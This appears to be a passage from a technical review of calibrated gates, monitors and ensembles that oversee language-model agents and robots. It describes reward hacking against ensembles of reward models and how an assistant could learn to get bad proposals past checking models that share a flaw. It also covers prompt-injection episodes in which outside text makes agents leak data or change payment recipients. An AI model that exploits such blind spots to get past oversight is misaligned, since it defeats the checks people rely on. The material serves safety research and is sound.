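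Missing information causes a related problem. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) used five models of simulated motorway traffic in which each nearby vehicle was hidden half the time. Hidden vehicles appeared as zeros in both the models' inputs and the observations they learned to predict, so the models could agree on the next observation without representing where the hidden vehicles were.

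Haklidir used ensemble disagreement during training to set how much help a driving policy got from a teacher that could see everything, rather than to gate the policy's actions. The help fell to its minimum within about the first 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. A fixed schedule that reduced the help gradually, with no ensemble, averaged a score of 116.5 over three runs, compared with 89.2 for the disagreement-based method. Haklidir proposes training the ensemble to predict the full traffic situation, but did not test this.

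### Mistakes that language models share

A company that uses language models can build an ensemble without training anything, by sending each invoice to models from several providers. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option.

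In the first collection, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33%. In the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. If two models are both wrong on 10% of a company's invoices and agree on 60% of those, a gate that allows payment whenever they agree will allow a wrong payment on 6% of all invoices.

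Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the models' probabilities. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but checking whether they agree may catch a smaller share of those mistakes.

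Shared errors also affect systems in which one model checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the grader's own provider.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which. Shared errors may not be the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, since it also counted weak models as much as strong ones. The experiment did not test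 a gate that acts only when all the models agree.

Voting can still work when wrong answers are scattered. If 40% of models reach the right answer to a mathematical problem and the rest reach many different wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that voting can therefore succeed on open-ended problems even when the models' votes are strongly correlated. In a choice between two suppliers, every model that is wrong picks the same one, so the right supplier would lose with 40% of the votes.

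The paper also gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With nine models and a correlation of 0.44, the result is about two. Adding more models could never raise it above 1/0.44, or about 2.3. A correlation this high is realistic: a 2026 study by Kohli, cited in later work on shared errors, found that nine leading models used as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

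Correlated errors also affect how many votes a gate should require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to votes from 28 language models on four tasks. When errors are correlated, a majority vote can still be wrong however large the committee gets. Correlation can also change the best number of votes to require, particularly when accepting a bad case is worse than rejecting a good one.

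### Different model families and shared errors

Choosing models from different families seems an obvious way to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 openly available models from five families. Pairs of models judged whether the same claims were true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

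p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 4.2%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 would reduce this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept 8% of false claims would give the same reduction.

The experiment used probes, simple classifiers that assess a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would do better to test particular pairs than to rely on choosing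 models from different families.

Probes together accepted fewer false claims than written answers did (9.1% compared with 13.3%). Gorbett and colleagues attribute this to the probes' greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the written answers.

The study also introduced a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "this invoice is from Meridian Print" and "this invoice is not from Meridian Print". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one.

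In the experiment, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes. The contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. Each pair contained one true and one false claim, so the figures would probably be lower for a company whose assistant is usually right. The method misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

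To find more of the shared errors, the researchers trained a detector on examples with known answers. Among claims that both models had accepted, it scored a false claim higher than a true one 82% of the time on new claims from the same data sets, but only 64% to 66% of the time on unfamiliar data sets. A detector trained on invoices might therefore be much less useful for a new kind of document.

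### Optimising against an ensemble

Mistakes that ensemble members share matter more when a system learns to get high scores from those members. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and get high scores for poor responses, which is called reward hacking. With an ensemble of reward models, a response gains less if only one member overrates it.

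*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models both in training and when choosing the best of several finished responses. Ensembles did better than single reward models. The benefit was larger when the members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) than when they differed only in the final stage. But even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because some flawed responses led all the members to make similar errors.

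*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation. As an ensemble grows, the members' independent errors cancel out, and the trained model approaches the one that would be best according to their average reward. If the members share a bias, it remains in the average however large the ensemble is.

A hypothetical example shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Suppose three models check an assistant's proposals, and each wrongly approves 5% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three approve about one bad proposal in 8,000. If the assistant submits 100 different bad proposals for the same invoice, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1.2%. But if 1% of bad proposals contain a flaw that fools all three models, the chance is at least 63%.

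This can happen without the assistant intending any harm. If a company rewards the assistant for completing payments without interrupting the bookkeeper, training will favour whatever gets past the gate, including proposals that the checking models all misjudge. The company would need to recalibrate the gate on newly labelled proposals, as it would after any change of policy.

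## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers calibrated single answers from language models before calibrating actions. Free-text answers are too numerous to list, so a method cannot build a prediction set by scoring every possible one. *Conformal Language Modeling*, by Quach and colleagues (2024), samples answers one at a time and drops poor or repetitive ones. It uses a stopping rule, set from calibration data, to end sampling once the set is likely enough to contain an acceptable answer.

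*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a method that splits an answer into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each and removes those below a threshold. For each calibration answer, the method finds the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims. A threshold high enough for about nine in ten of those answers will, by the usual rank argument, leave no false claims in at least 90% of new answers. If the filter removes every claim, the model has in effect abstained.

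An answer can still be useful with one claim removed, but an agent that skips a step may not be able to finish its task. A wrong step can also do damage before anyone reads the result. More recent work therefore calibrates gates that check an agent's actions before they run.

### A gate on phone actions

In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that operate phone apps by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen and the recent steps. "Cancel" and "Confirm" can therefore get different scores on the same screen. Steps that score above a threshold set by conformal risk control go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which recommends that the agent stop, reconsider or ask the user. Both models treat the user's goal as fixed, so they treat text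 on the screen as information, not as instructions.

In a test on a pool of 1,075 steps with a risk budget of 5%, the threshold came out at 0.952. The gate ran 967 steps, or 90%, and 26 of those were harmful, which is 2.4% of all steps and well within the budget. A threshold of 0.5 would have run 922 steps, six of them harmful. The 0.952 threshold therefore added 45 steps, 20 of them harmful, a far higher rate than among the other 922.

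The result is oddly far below 5%. The rule picks the loosest threshold that fits the budget, and 1,075 steps would allow 52 harmful executions. This may be because many steps had the same score, or because the threshold came from a different sample.

Feng and colleagues write that a budget of 1% ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their method does not guarantee this, because it limits harmful autonomous actions as a share of all proposed actions, not as a share of those the agent carries out (the selective risk). The two rates were close in this test, at 2.4% of proposed actions and 2.7% of those carried out, because the gate let nine in ten steps run.

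The guarantee also covers only steps that the gate approves. When the researchers tested the gate together with the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the system ran 93.3% of steps, and harmful executions rose to 5.67% of all steps, above the budget. If the two tests used the same steps and labels, the full system ran 36 more steps than the gate alone and 35 more harmful steps. The most likely explanation is that the Diagnostician released some steps that the gate had deferred. Replacing the Diagnostician with simple rules raised harmful executions further, to 8.84%.

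The main results come from 150 tasks designed to elicit harmful actions from agents. Some tasks involved harmful requests, some included misleading text on the screen, and some made a damaging mistake likely. The table compares the full system with AutoGLM, the unguarded agent it was built on, and with a gate that blocks actions containing risky keywords.

| System | Harm, share of all steps | Harm, share of executed steps | "Goal achievement" |
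|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM, no gate | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.4% |
| AutoGLM, keyword gate | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.5% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.8% |

The guarded agent caused harm on a larger share of steps than the unguarded one, although a smaller share of its executed steps was harmful. A gate that only blocks actions cannot add harm on a fixed list of steps, so the agents must have taken different steps, perhaps because an agent that reconsiders a mistake gets further into the task and has more chances to do harm. The conformal guarantee did not cover these tasks because the 5% budget applied to the pool of 1,075 steps, and the tasks came from a different source.

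The rise in goal achievement from 44% to 80% may not mean that the agent finished more tasks. The appendix defines the measure as the share of steps executed, but by that definition an agent without a gate should score 100%. Some of the harm figures are inconsistent too. Harm as a share of executed steps can't be lower than harm as a share of all steps, yet it is for three of the eight systems in the full comparison, including the keyword gate. These numbers are too unreliable to show that the gate made the agent safer.

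Other tests show the system's drawbacks more clearly. On 150 harmless tasks, it used the Diagnostician in only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a public collection of safe and unsafe phone sessions, it flagged 76% of the unsafe sessions, compared with 44% for AutoGLM alone, but it also flagged 54% of the safe ones, compared with 26%. On 20 ordinary phone tasks, the guarded agent completed eight and the unguarded one six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average step took 21.4 seconds with the gate and 20.5 without it.

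### Counting harm by episode

Someone who hands over a whole task may care less about the average rate of harm per step than about whether anything goes wrong at all. Suppose an assistant reads a supplier's bank details, copies them into a note and later emails the note to another company. Only the last step does harm, and nobody could tell that it was harmful by looking at that step alone. In a long task, that one step barely raises the rate of harm per step.

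*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates on episodes instead. In its method, CARB, the gate stops the agent for good at the first action that scores above the threshold and hands the task to a person or an isolated test environment. CARB records harmful events in five categories, such as payments, irreversible changes and leaks of private data. An episode's loss is 1 if any event has been recorded by the time the gate stops the agent, and 0 otherwise. An event stays on the record even if the harm is later repaired.

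Stopping the agent for good at its first deferral solves two problems with calibrating on episodes. First, a looser threshold can only let the agent get further, so it can never reduce the loss, and the usual proof of conformal risk control applies. Second, the researchers can reuse old logs. An agent with a silent gate behaves exactly as it would without one until the first deferral, so they can replay a log, find where each threshold would have stopped the agent and check the ledger at that point. Steps within an episode can depend on each other in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable.

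The main test used AgentDojo, an environment in which agents do office tasks and some of the material they read contains instructions the user did not give. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, each produced 984 episodes without a gate. Harm occurred in 130 of the Qwen2.5 episodes and 221 of the Qwen3 episodes. Yu and colleagues split each model's episodes in half 200 times, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

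They also built a gate that controls harm per step, calculated for each episode by dividing one harmful event by the number of actions that ran. The table shows its average results.

| Model | Risk budget | Harm per step | Episodes with harm | Episodes with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
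| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The per-step gate met its own budget every time, but in three of the four settings it allowed as many harmful episodes as having no gate. The ratio between the two rates suggests that a harmful episode typically had only about five actions, so this can happen even when episodes are short.

The per-step gate is a simplified stand-in for methods like CORA. It received only the proposed action as input, while the episode gates in this test also received some of the history, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

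The gates calibrated on episodes kept the average share of harmful episodes within the budget, but they interrupted a lot of work. Without a gate, Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks. With a 5% budget, one of the better episode gates stopped Qwen2.5 in 51.5% of episodes, and the agent completed 16.8% of tasks alone. For Qwen3 at the same budget, the gate stopped 99% of episodes, so the agent completed almost no tasks alone. With a 10% budget, Qwen3 completed 10.7% of tasks alone.

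### How much history the gate should see

A gate needs some history to detect a leak, because an email with private data can look the same as a harmless one. Suppose 20% of episodes end in a harmful email and the rest in a harmless one, and the gate's scores are the same for both. To keep harm within 5% of episodes, the gate has to block at least three quarters of the harmful emails and, because the scores are the same, at least three quarters of the harmless ones too.

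G-CARB, the second method in the paper, selects the relevant history with a graph. It links earlier records to the proposed action if they share an identifier or an exact piece of text, then passes on every record that lies on a path from private data to an outgoing action. The ledger still covers the whole episode. A fixed formula turns the selected records into a risk score, so the gate doesn't have to call another language model.

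At a 5% budget, Qwen2.5 completed 10 percentage points more of its tasks with G-CARB than with a gate that used the full history, and Qwen3 completed 8 points more at a 10% budget. G-CARB used roughly half as many records. But choosing the same number of earlier records at random worked about as well. The formula raises the risk score whenever the history contains private data or suspicious text, even if neither is related to the proposed action. Removing records, even at random, therefore lowers many scores and prevents unnecessary stops.

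The graph did help in tests that the researchers designed to require it. One test contained 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless episodes. The gates stopped every leak, whether they used the graph, random records or the full history. But the gate with the full history also stopped a third of the harmless episodes, and the gate with random records stopped two thirds, while G-CARB stopped none. In a related test with equal numbers of leaks and harmless episodes, harm returned to its unguarded level of 50% when the evidence that the graph relies on was removed. How often real work resembles these constructed cases is unknown.

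### What replayed logs cannot show

A log contains only what the agent did without a gate. Researchers can use it to find where a gate that gives no warning would have stopped the agent, but not what the person taking over would have done. A warning before the stop could change the agent's later actions, so testing a gate that gives warnings requires running new episodes.

Yu and colleagues ran one check with live agents, on 64 episodes. In the main part of the check, the gate's scores and decisions for all 135 proposed actions matched those recomputed with the same code. This confirms that the software worked as designed but doesn't measure whether people were better off with the gate.

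The 200 splits also reuse the same 984 episodes, so they are not independent experiments. They show how much the results depend on which episodes go into calibration. If the ledger omits a type of harm, that harm is missing from every split, and nobody has independently checked the ledger for errors.

### Separate budgets for the riskiest details

Averaging over a whole action can hide harm, just as averaging over steps can. For example, text from a supplier's email may properly shape the message attached to a payment, but it should not change the recipient against the user's wishes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each type of detail in an action its own risk budget and threshold. The types include targets (such as recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content.

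About 12% of the details in the data were targets. If all the errors fall on targets, an overall limit of 1% allows errors in about 8% of them. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on targets, the company would have to set the overall limit at 0.12%, which would also block much harmless content. In one benchmark test with an overall limit of 10%, the measured error rate was only 2.9%, yet the gate let through every target that outside text had changed.

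Rahman and colleagues replayed episodes from six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows average results on AgentDojo for a score that doesn't require knowing the right answers. "Compromised" is the share of attacked episodes in which outside text changed at least one high-risk detail.

| Gate | Compromised | Tasks completed if the gate blocks the action | Tasks completed if it restores a trusted value |
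|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| One conformal threshold | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Separate conformal thresholds | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Separate thresholds removed the measured harm, but the gate also blocked or changed 30.6% of the harmless details. Restoring a trusted value, such as the account number on file, let the agents complete far more work than blocking the whole action did. These completion rates are estimates, because the researchers did not rerun the agents after the gate made a change.

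Rare details are hard to certify. A calibration sample contained between zero and 22 credentials, depending on the model and the split. The lowest budget the method could certify for credentials averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o, the model with the most favourable result. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined credentials with other high-risk details and certified the group at 1%. They observed no credential errors, but the certificate covers only the group's average, so it does not solve the problem that the separate budgets were meant to solve.

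The protection the budgets give also depends on how often outsiders try to interfere. In the test data, outsiders tried to influence 85% to 94% of the targets. If they try with only 1% of the targets in real use, a gate could let every attempt succeed and still meet a 1% budget. The paper offers a version that avoids this problem by calibrating only on targets that someone has tried to influence.

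Most of the benefit came from using separate thresholds for each type of detail, not from the conformal correction. In eight tests with new models or conditions and unchanged thresholds, separate thresholds met a 2% budget for targets every time, whether set with the conformal rule or a plain error limit. A single conformal threshold met it 57.5% of the time. The conformal rule did help after the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions. It then met the budget in 97.5% of tests, compared with 89.4% for the plain limit.

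### Letting several models confer before acting

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, tested a gate on a group of models that discuss each question. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered multiple-choice questions in up to four rounds, reading each other's responses between rounds. After each round, the gate accepted the leading answer or let the discussion continue. If it had accepted no answer by the end, it deferred to a person.

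The gate averages the models' probabilities and records the leading answer's probability and its lead over the second answer. It looks up the past discussions with the most similar values and calculates the share in which the leading answer was right. It subtracts an allowance from that share for differences between the cases and another for chance. It acts if the result is high enough.

The allowance for chance is √(ln(Tm/δ)/(2k)), where k is the number of similar cases, T the number of rounds, m the number of values of k that the gate tries, and δ the accepted chance of a bad calibration sample. The experiments used T = 4, m = 3, δ = 3% and at most 512 similar cases, giving an allowance of 7.7 percentage points. Even if the models had been right in all 512 cases, the gate could treat the answer as at most 92.3% reliable. The risk budget must also cover δ and another 2% for information lost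 in the two-number summary, so with these settings the gate can never act if the budget is below about 12.7%. A budget of 6% would require about 30,000 similar cases, all of them correct.

The next table shows results on six question sets, averaged over ten random splits. Wrong actions are given as a share of all questions, including those the gate deferred.

| Questions | Error rate without a gate | Risk budget | Share acted on | Wrong actions |
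|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 3.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 4.4% |
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.0% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 2.7% |
| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 9.4% |

On the first four sets, the gate used only 9% to 12% of its budget. That was expected, because the researchers chose each budget so that wrong actions in a trial on training data would use no more than a tenth of it. Every budget is also higher than the error rate without a gate, so a system that accepted every final answer would also have stayed within budget. The accuracy of the accepted answers is more impressive. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gate acted on 84% of questions and was right on 96% of those.

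Wang and colleagues also tuned a much simpler gate, a plain confidence threshold, to act on the same share of questions as their method. Its accuracy on the first four sets was within 0.4 percentage points of their method's. They argue that their method has the advantage of turning a stated budget into a rule before use. But the guarantee requires that similar discussions have similar accuracy and that little information is lost by using the two numbers, and neither condition can be proved from the calibration data. The tests also used questions rather than actions with consequences.

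Discussion between models can invalidate a calibration. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found that coverage calibrated at 90% on models answering alone fell to about 74% when the models read other agents' unanimous wrong answers. A company that lets its models discuss cases should therefore calibrate on cases they have discussed, as Wang and colleagues did, and recalibrate if the other agents change.

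### Confidence during long tasks

Many gates could start from the simplest signal, the agent's own estimate of whether it will succeed. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) review 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and add experiments of their own. They found almost no work on agents from before 2024, and no shared collection of agent episodes from several fields for comparing methods.

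In the experiments, agents estimated at every step how likely they were to finish the task correctly. In one task, HotpotQA, an agent has up to six steps to answer a question by looking up facts in several articles. The other, ALFWorld, is a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to do a chore. The table shows the average estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

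| Task and model | Success rate | Early in the task | Late in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7% | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four agents were much more overconfident late in the task, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 estimates. Successful episodes tend to end early, so most of those still running later fail, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough. With Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, 77% of the episodes that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit.

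An average over all steps can hide overconfidence in the late ones. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard correction fitted to all the estimates together reduced the average calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 percentage points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A gate with one threshold for the whole task would therefore let the agent act alone too often near the end. Separate thresholds for early and late steps could help, but few episodes last long enough to calibrate the late ones.

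On ALFWorld, the step number predicted success better than the agent's own estimate of success did. For a random pair of steps, one from a successful episode and one from a failed episode, Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was higher for the successful one only 53% of the time. A prediction based on the step number alone ranked them correctly 76% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B's estimates did so only 29% of the time, which is worse than chance. With Gemini on HotpotQA, where most episodes were short, the agent's estimates ranked episodes better than the step number did. A company would have to test both signals on its own tasks.

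Lin and colleagues could also check individual steps on ALFWorld, because the software can calculate how far the agent is from its goal. They counted a step as correct if it did not move the agent further away. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance of getting that far without a mistake, but the actual figure was 62%. Mistakes tended to occur in the same episodes, so treating steps as independent overstated the share of episodes with a mistake.

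A single mistake was still a strong sign of failure, as only 10% of Qwen3.5-9B's episodes with a mistake succeeded. At the first wrong step, the agent's average confidence in its action was 86%, so a gate that asked for help only below 80% would probably have let many of those steps through.

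## Experiments with robots

A physical robot can do damage in a single step. If a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, a wrong guess could start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Robots That Ask For Help* to introduce KnowNo, an early system that applied conformal prediction to decide when a robot directed by a language model could act alone.

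### Robots that ask before acting

In KnowNo, a language model (Google's PaLM 2 in most tests) writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If only one option has enough confidence to enter the prediction set, the robot acts. Otherwise a person picks the right step from the set, or halts the robot if the right step is missing.

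Using letters avoids the problem that a sentence's probability depends on its length. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot had to ask in 32% of cases in the easiest simulated setting, compared with 18% when they used letters.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot observes next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. For each calibration task, they record the lowest confidence the model assigned to any of the right steps. If it assigned them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the task's value is 0.4. They set the threshold so that the desired share of tasks have a value at or above it. In those tasks, the prediction set includes the right step every time, so the robot can use the same threshold at each step before the later steps are known.

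The calibration tasks assume that all earlier steps were correct. The robot meets this assumption until a prediction set first misses the right step, because until then it has either found the right step itself or got it from the person. The guarantee therefore covers the whole task without a separate risk budget for each step.

Each threshold came from 400 calibration tasks. Labeling them took about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that the success rate would meet the target. With 400 tasks and a target of 85%, that means calibrating for average coverage of about 89%.

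In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions. Of six methods tested with 200 trials per setting, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85% target. The robot asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual word for an object, 69% when it left the position unclear ("next to the green bowl") and 79% when it left the number unclear ("a few blocks").

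One of the other methods, a kind of ensemble, ran the model with 20 different sets of examples and counted how often it chose each option. This worked well when the target was loose, but it took 20 times as much computation. In some scenes none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so asking more often could not raise the success rate beyond a certain point.

The table shows results from two tests with physical robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. Each method that could ask for help had 50 trials. In the second, a mobile robot fetched, stored or threw away objects in an office kitchen. The "uncalibrated sets" method adds options, starting with the most confident, until their total confidence passes a fixed level. The researchers tuned that level in simulation to match KnowNo's planning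 success.

| Test and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a help request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, uncalibrated sets | None | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated sets | None | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

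KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer requests for help than the uncalibrated sets required. But its guarantee covers only the choice of each step, and the kitchen robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time even when the plan was right. As a result, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, well below the 85% target.

The sorting robot's success rate doesn't show how often it did something wrong on its own. The robot finished only four of its 50 trials without asking a person for help, so the rate mostly reflects assisted work. The failures also include trials in which the person halted the robot because the right step was missing, and such a halt may do no harm.

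A worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In a version of the kitchen test without the robot, GPT-3.5 favoured certain answer letters regardless of which options they labelled. Planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of cases in which the system asked for help rose from 67% to 86%.

The gate can also miss an ambiguity that a person would notice. In one kitchen scene, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", and the robot could see a Coke, a Sprite and two drawers. The prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot did not ask. This happened to be what the person wanted. Ren and colleagues attributed the single-option set to the model's bias towards top drawers.

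Later systems try to reduce how often the robot asks for help or make its questions easier to answer. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, and reports fewer requests for help than the methods it was compared with. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes people always answer correctly, and proposes a way to ask questions that are easier to answer.

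### Planning around people

A robot that moves among people can use conformal prediction to decide how much room to leave them. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, start with a network that predicts where each pedestrian will walk. They compare its predictions with recorded paths to calibrate an error radius for each future moment. The planner draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position, adds any extra safety distance the user wants, and looks for a route that stays outside. It repeats this at every step with new observations.

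The method uses the union bound to cover a whole trip. If the allowed chance of error is 5% over 20 steps, each step is allowed 0.25%, which makes the circles larger. In a simulation with three pedestrians and 2,000 calibration paths, the circles contained the pedestrians throughout 498 of 500 test runs, or 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%. Larger circles mean longer detours, but updating the plan at every step partly offset this. It lowered the average penalty per trip, based on the squares of the robot's speeds, by 11% compared with a plan fixed at the start.

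In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians. It broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs, within the 5% allowed. If the runs were independent, this gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 4.7%.

That result is not a strict test of the theorem, however. Each run had 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the budget by 30, so the union bound gives a limit of 10% for the full run. They chose 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration paths, and dividing by 60 would have set each radius to the largest error in the calibration set. They also used the smallest calibrated radius for each number of steps ahead, and let the planner break the distance rule, with a penalty, when it might otherwise have found no route.

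The proof assumes that the robot does not affect how people move. Lindemann and colleagues think this is roughly true of a cautious car, and their pedestrians followed paths collected in advance. Real pedestrians may react to the car. Suppose a car starts with large circles and gives everyone plenty of room. People walk straight on, so the predictions are accurate and recalibration shrinks the circles. The car then passes closer and faster, people stop or jump aside, and the prediction errors exceed the new radius.

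Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Their solution resembles the one that Cherenson and Panagou used for teams of drones:

1. Start with a radius large enough to be safe, and plan a route with it.
2. Drive the route many times, record how people move and calibrate a radius for this route.
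3. Calculate how far the next change of route could shift anyone's path, and add that distance to the radius.
4. Plan the new route and repeat.

For example, the car might start with a radius of 2 metres, and 1.2 metres might turn out to have been enough. If the planned change of route can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, the next radius must be at least 1.5 metres. The extra 0.3 metres keeps each new route within the risk budget, with a stated confidence, before the car drives it. Under further conditions, the radius and the route converge.

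Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. The method needs an upper limit on how strongly people react to a change in the robot's movement. Researchers can calculate this limit from a simulation's equations, but nobody has such equations for real pedestrians. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is very high, the robot may have no route left.

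Other methods provide less certainty. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) also alternates between planning and recalibration, and leaves real-world tests to future work. The method in *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) enlarges the forbidden region when another vehicle's behaviour stops matching the training data. According to *CoCoNav* (2026), prediction errors in a crowd can change with the surroundings, which makes the assumptions behind a fixed threshold hard to satisfy. Online methods such as the one in *Conformal Decision Theory* avoid those assumptions but react only after errors occur.

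### Stopping a task that is going wrong

Many newer robots use a learned policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Such a policy may not produce a list of options to choose from, so researchers instead monitor the robot as it works. A detector computes a failure score at every moment, and if the score crosses a threshold, an alarm stops the robot or calls a person.

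*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that uses the policy's internal activity and is trained on both successful and failed runs. Its alarm threshold is set from successful runs alone and varies over time. If new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, at most a fraction α of successful runs will ever set off the alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold with a different detector.

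This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so an alarm that never went off would satisfy it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges this and explains the choice by saying that a system that often raises false alarms is impractical to use. If the alarm serves as a gate on autonomous action, the threshold limits needless deferrals but not the rate of harmful actions. To limit missed failures to 5%, engineers would have to calibrate on at least 19 failed runs, and failures during deployment would have to resemble the ones in those runs.

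In practice, even the limit on false alarms often fails. When the SAFE detector was calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on unfamiliar ones, it came close to the intended false-alarm rate on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. Failures were also harder to recognise on unfamiliar tasks. On a physical Franka arm, the best detector in the study scored a failed run above a successful one at most 64% of the time on these tasks, compared with 50% by chance. In simulation, the better version of the SAFE detector averaged 78% on unfamiliar tasks.

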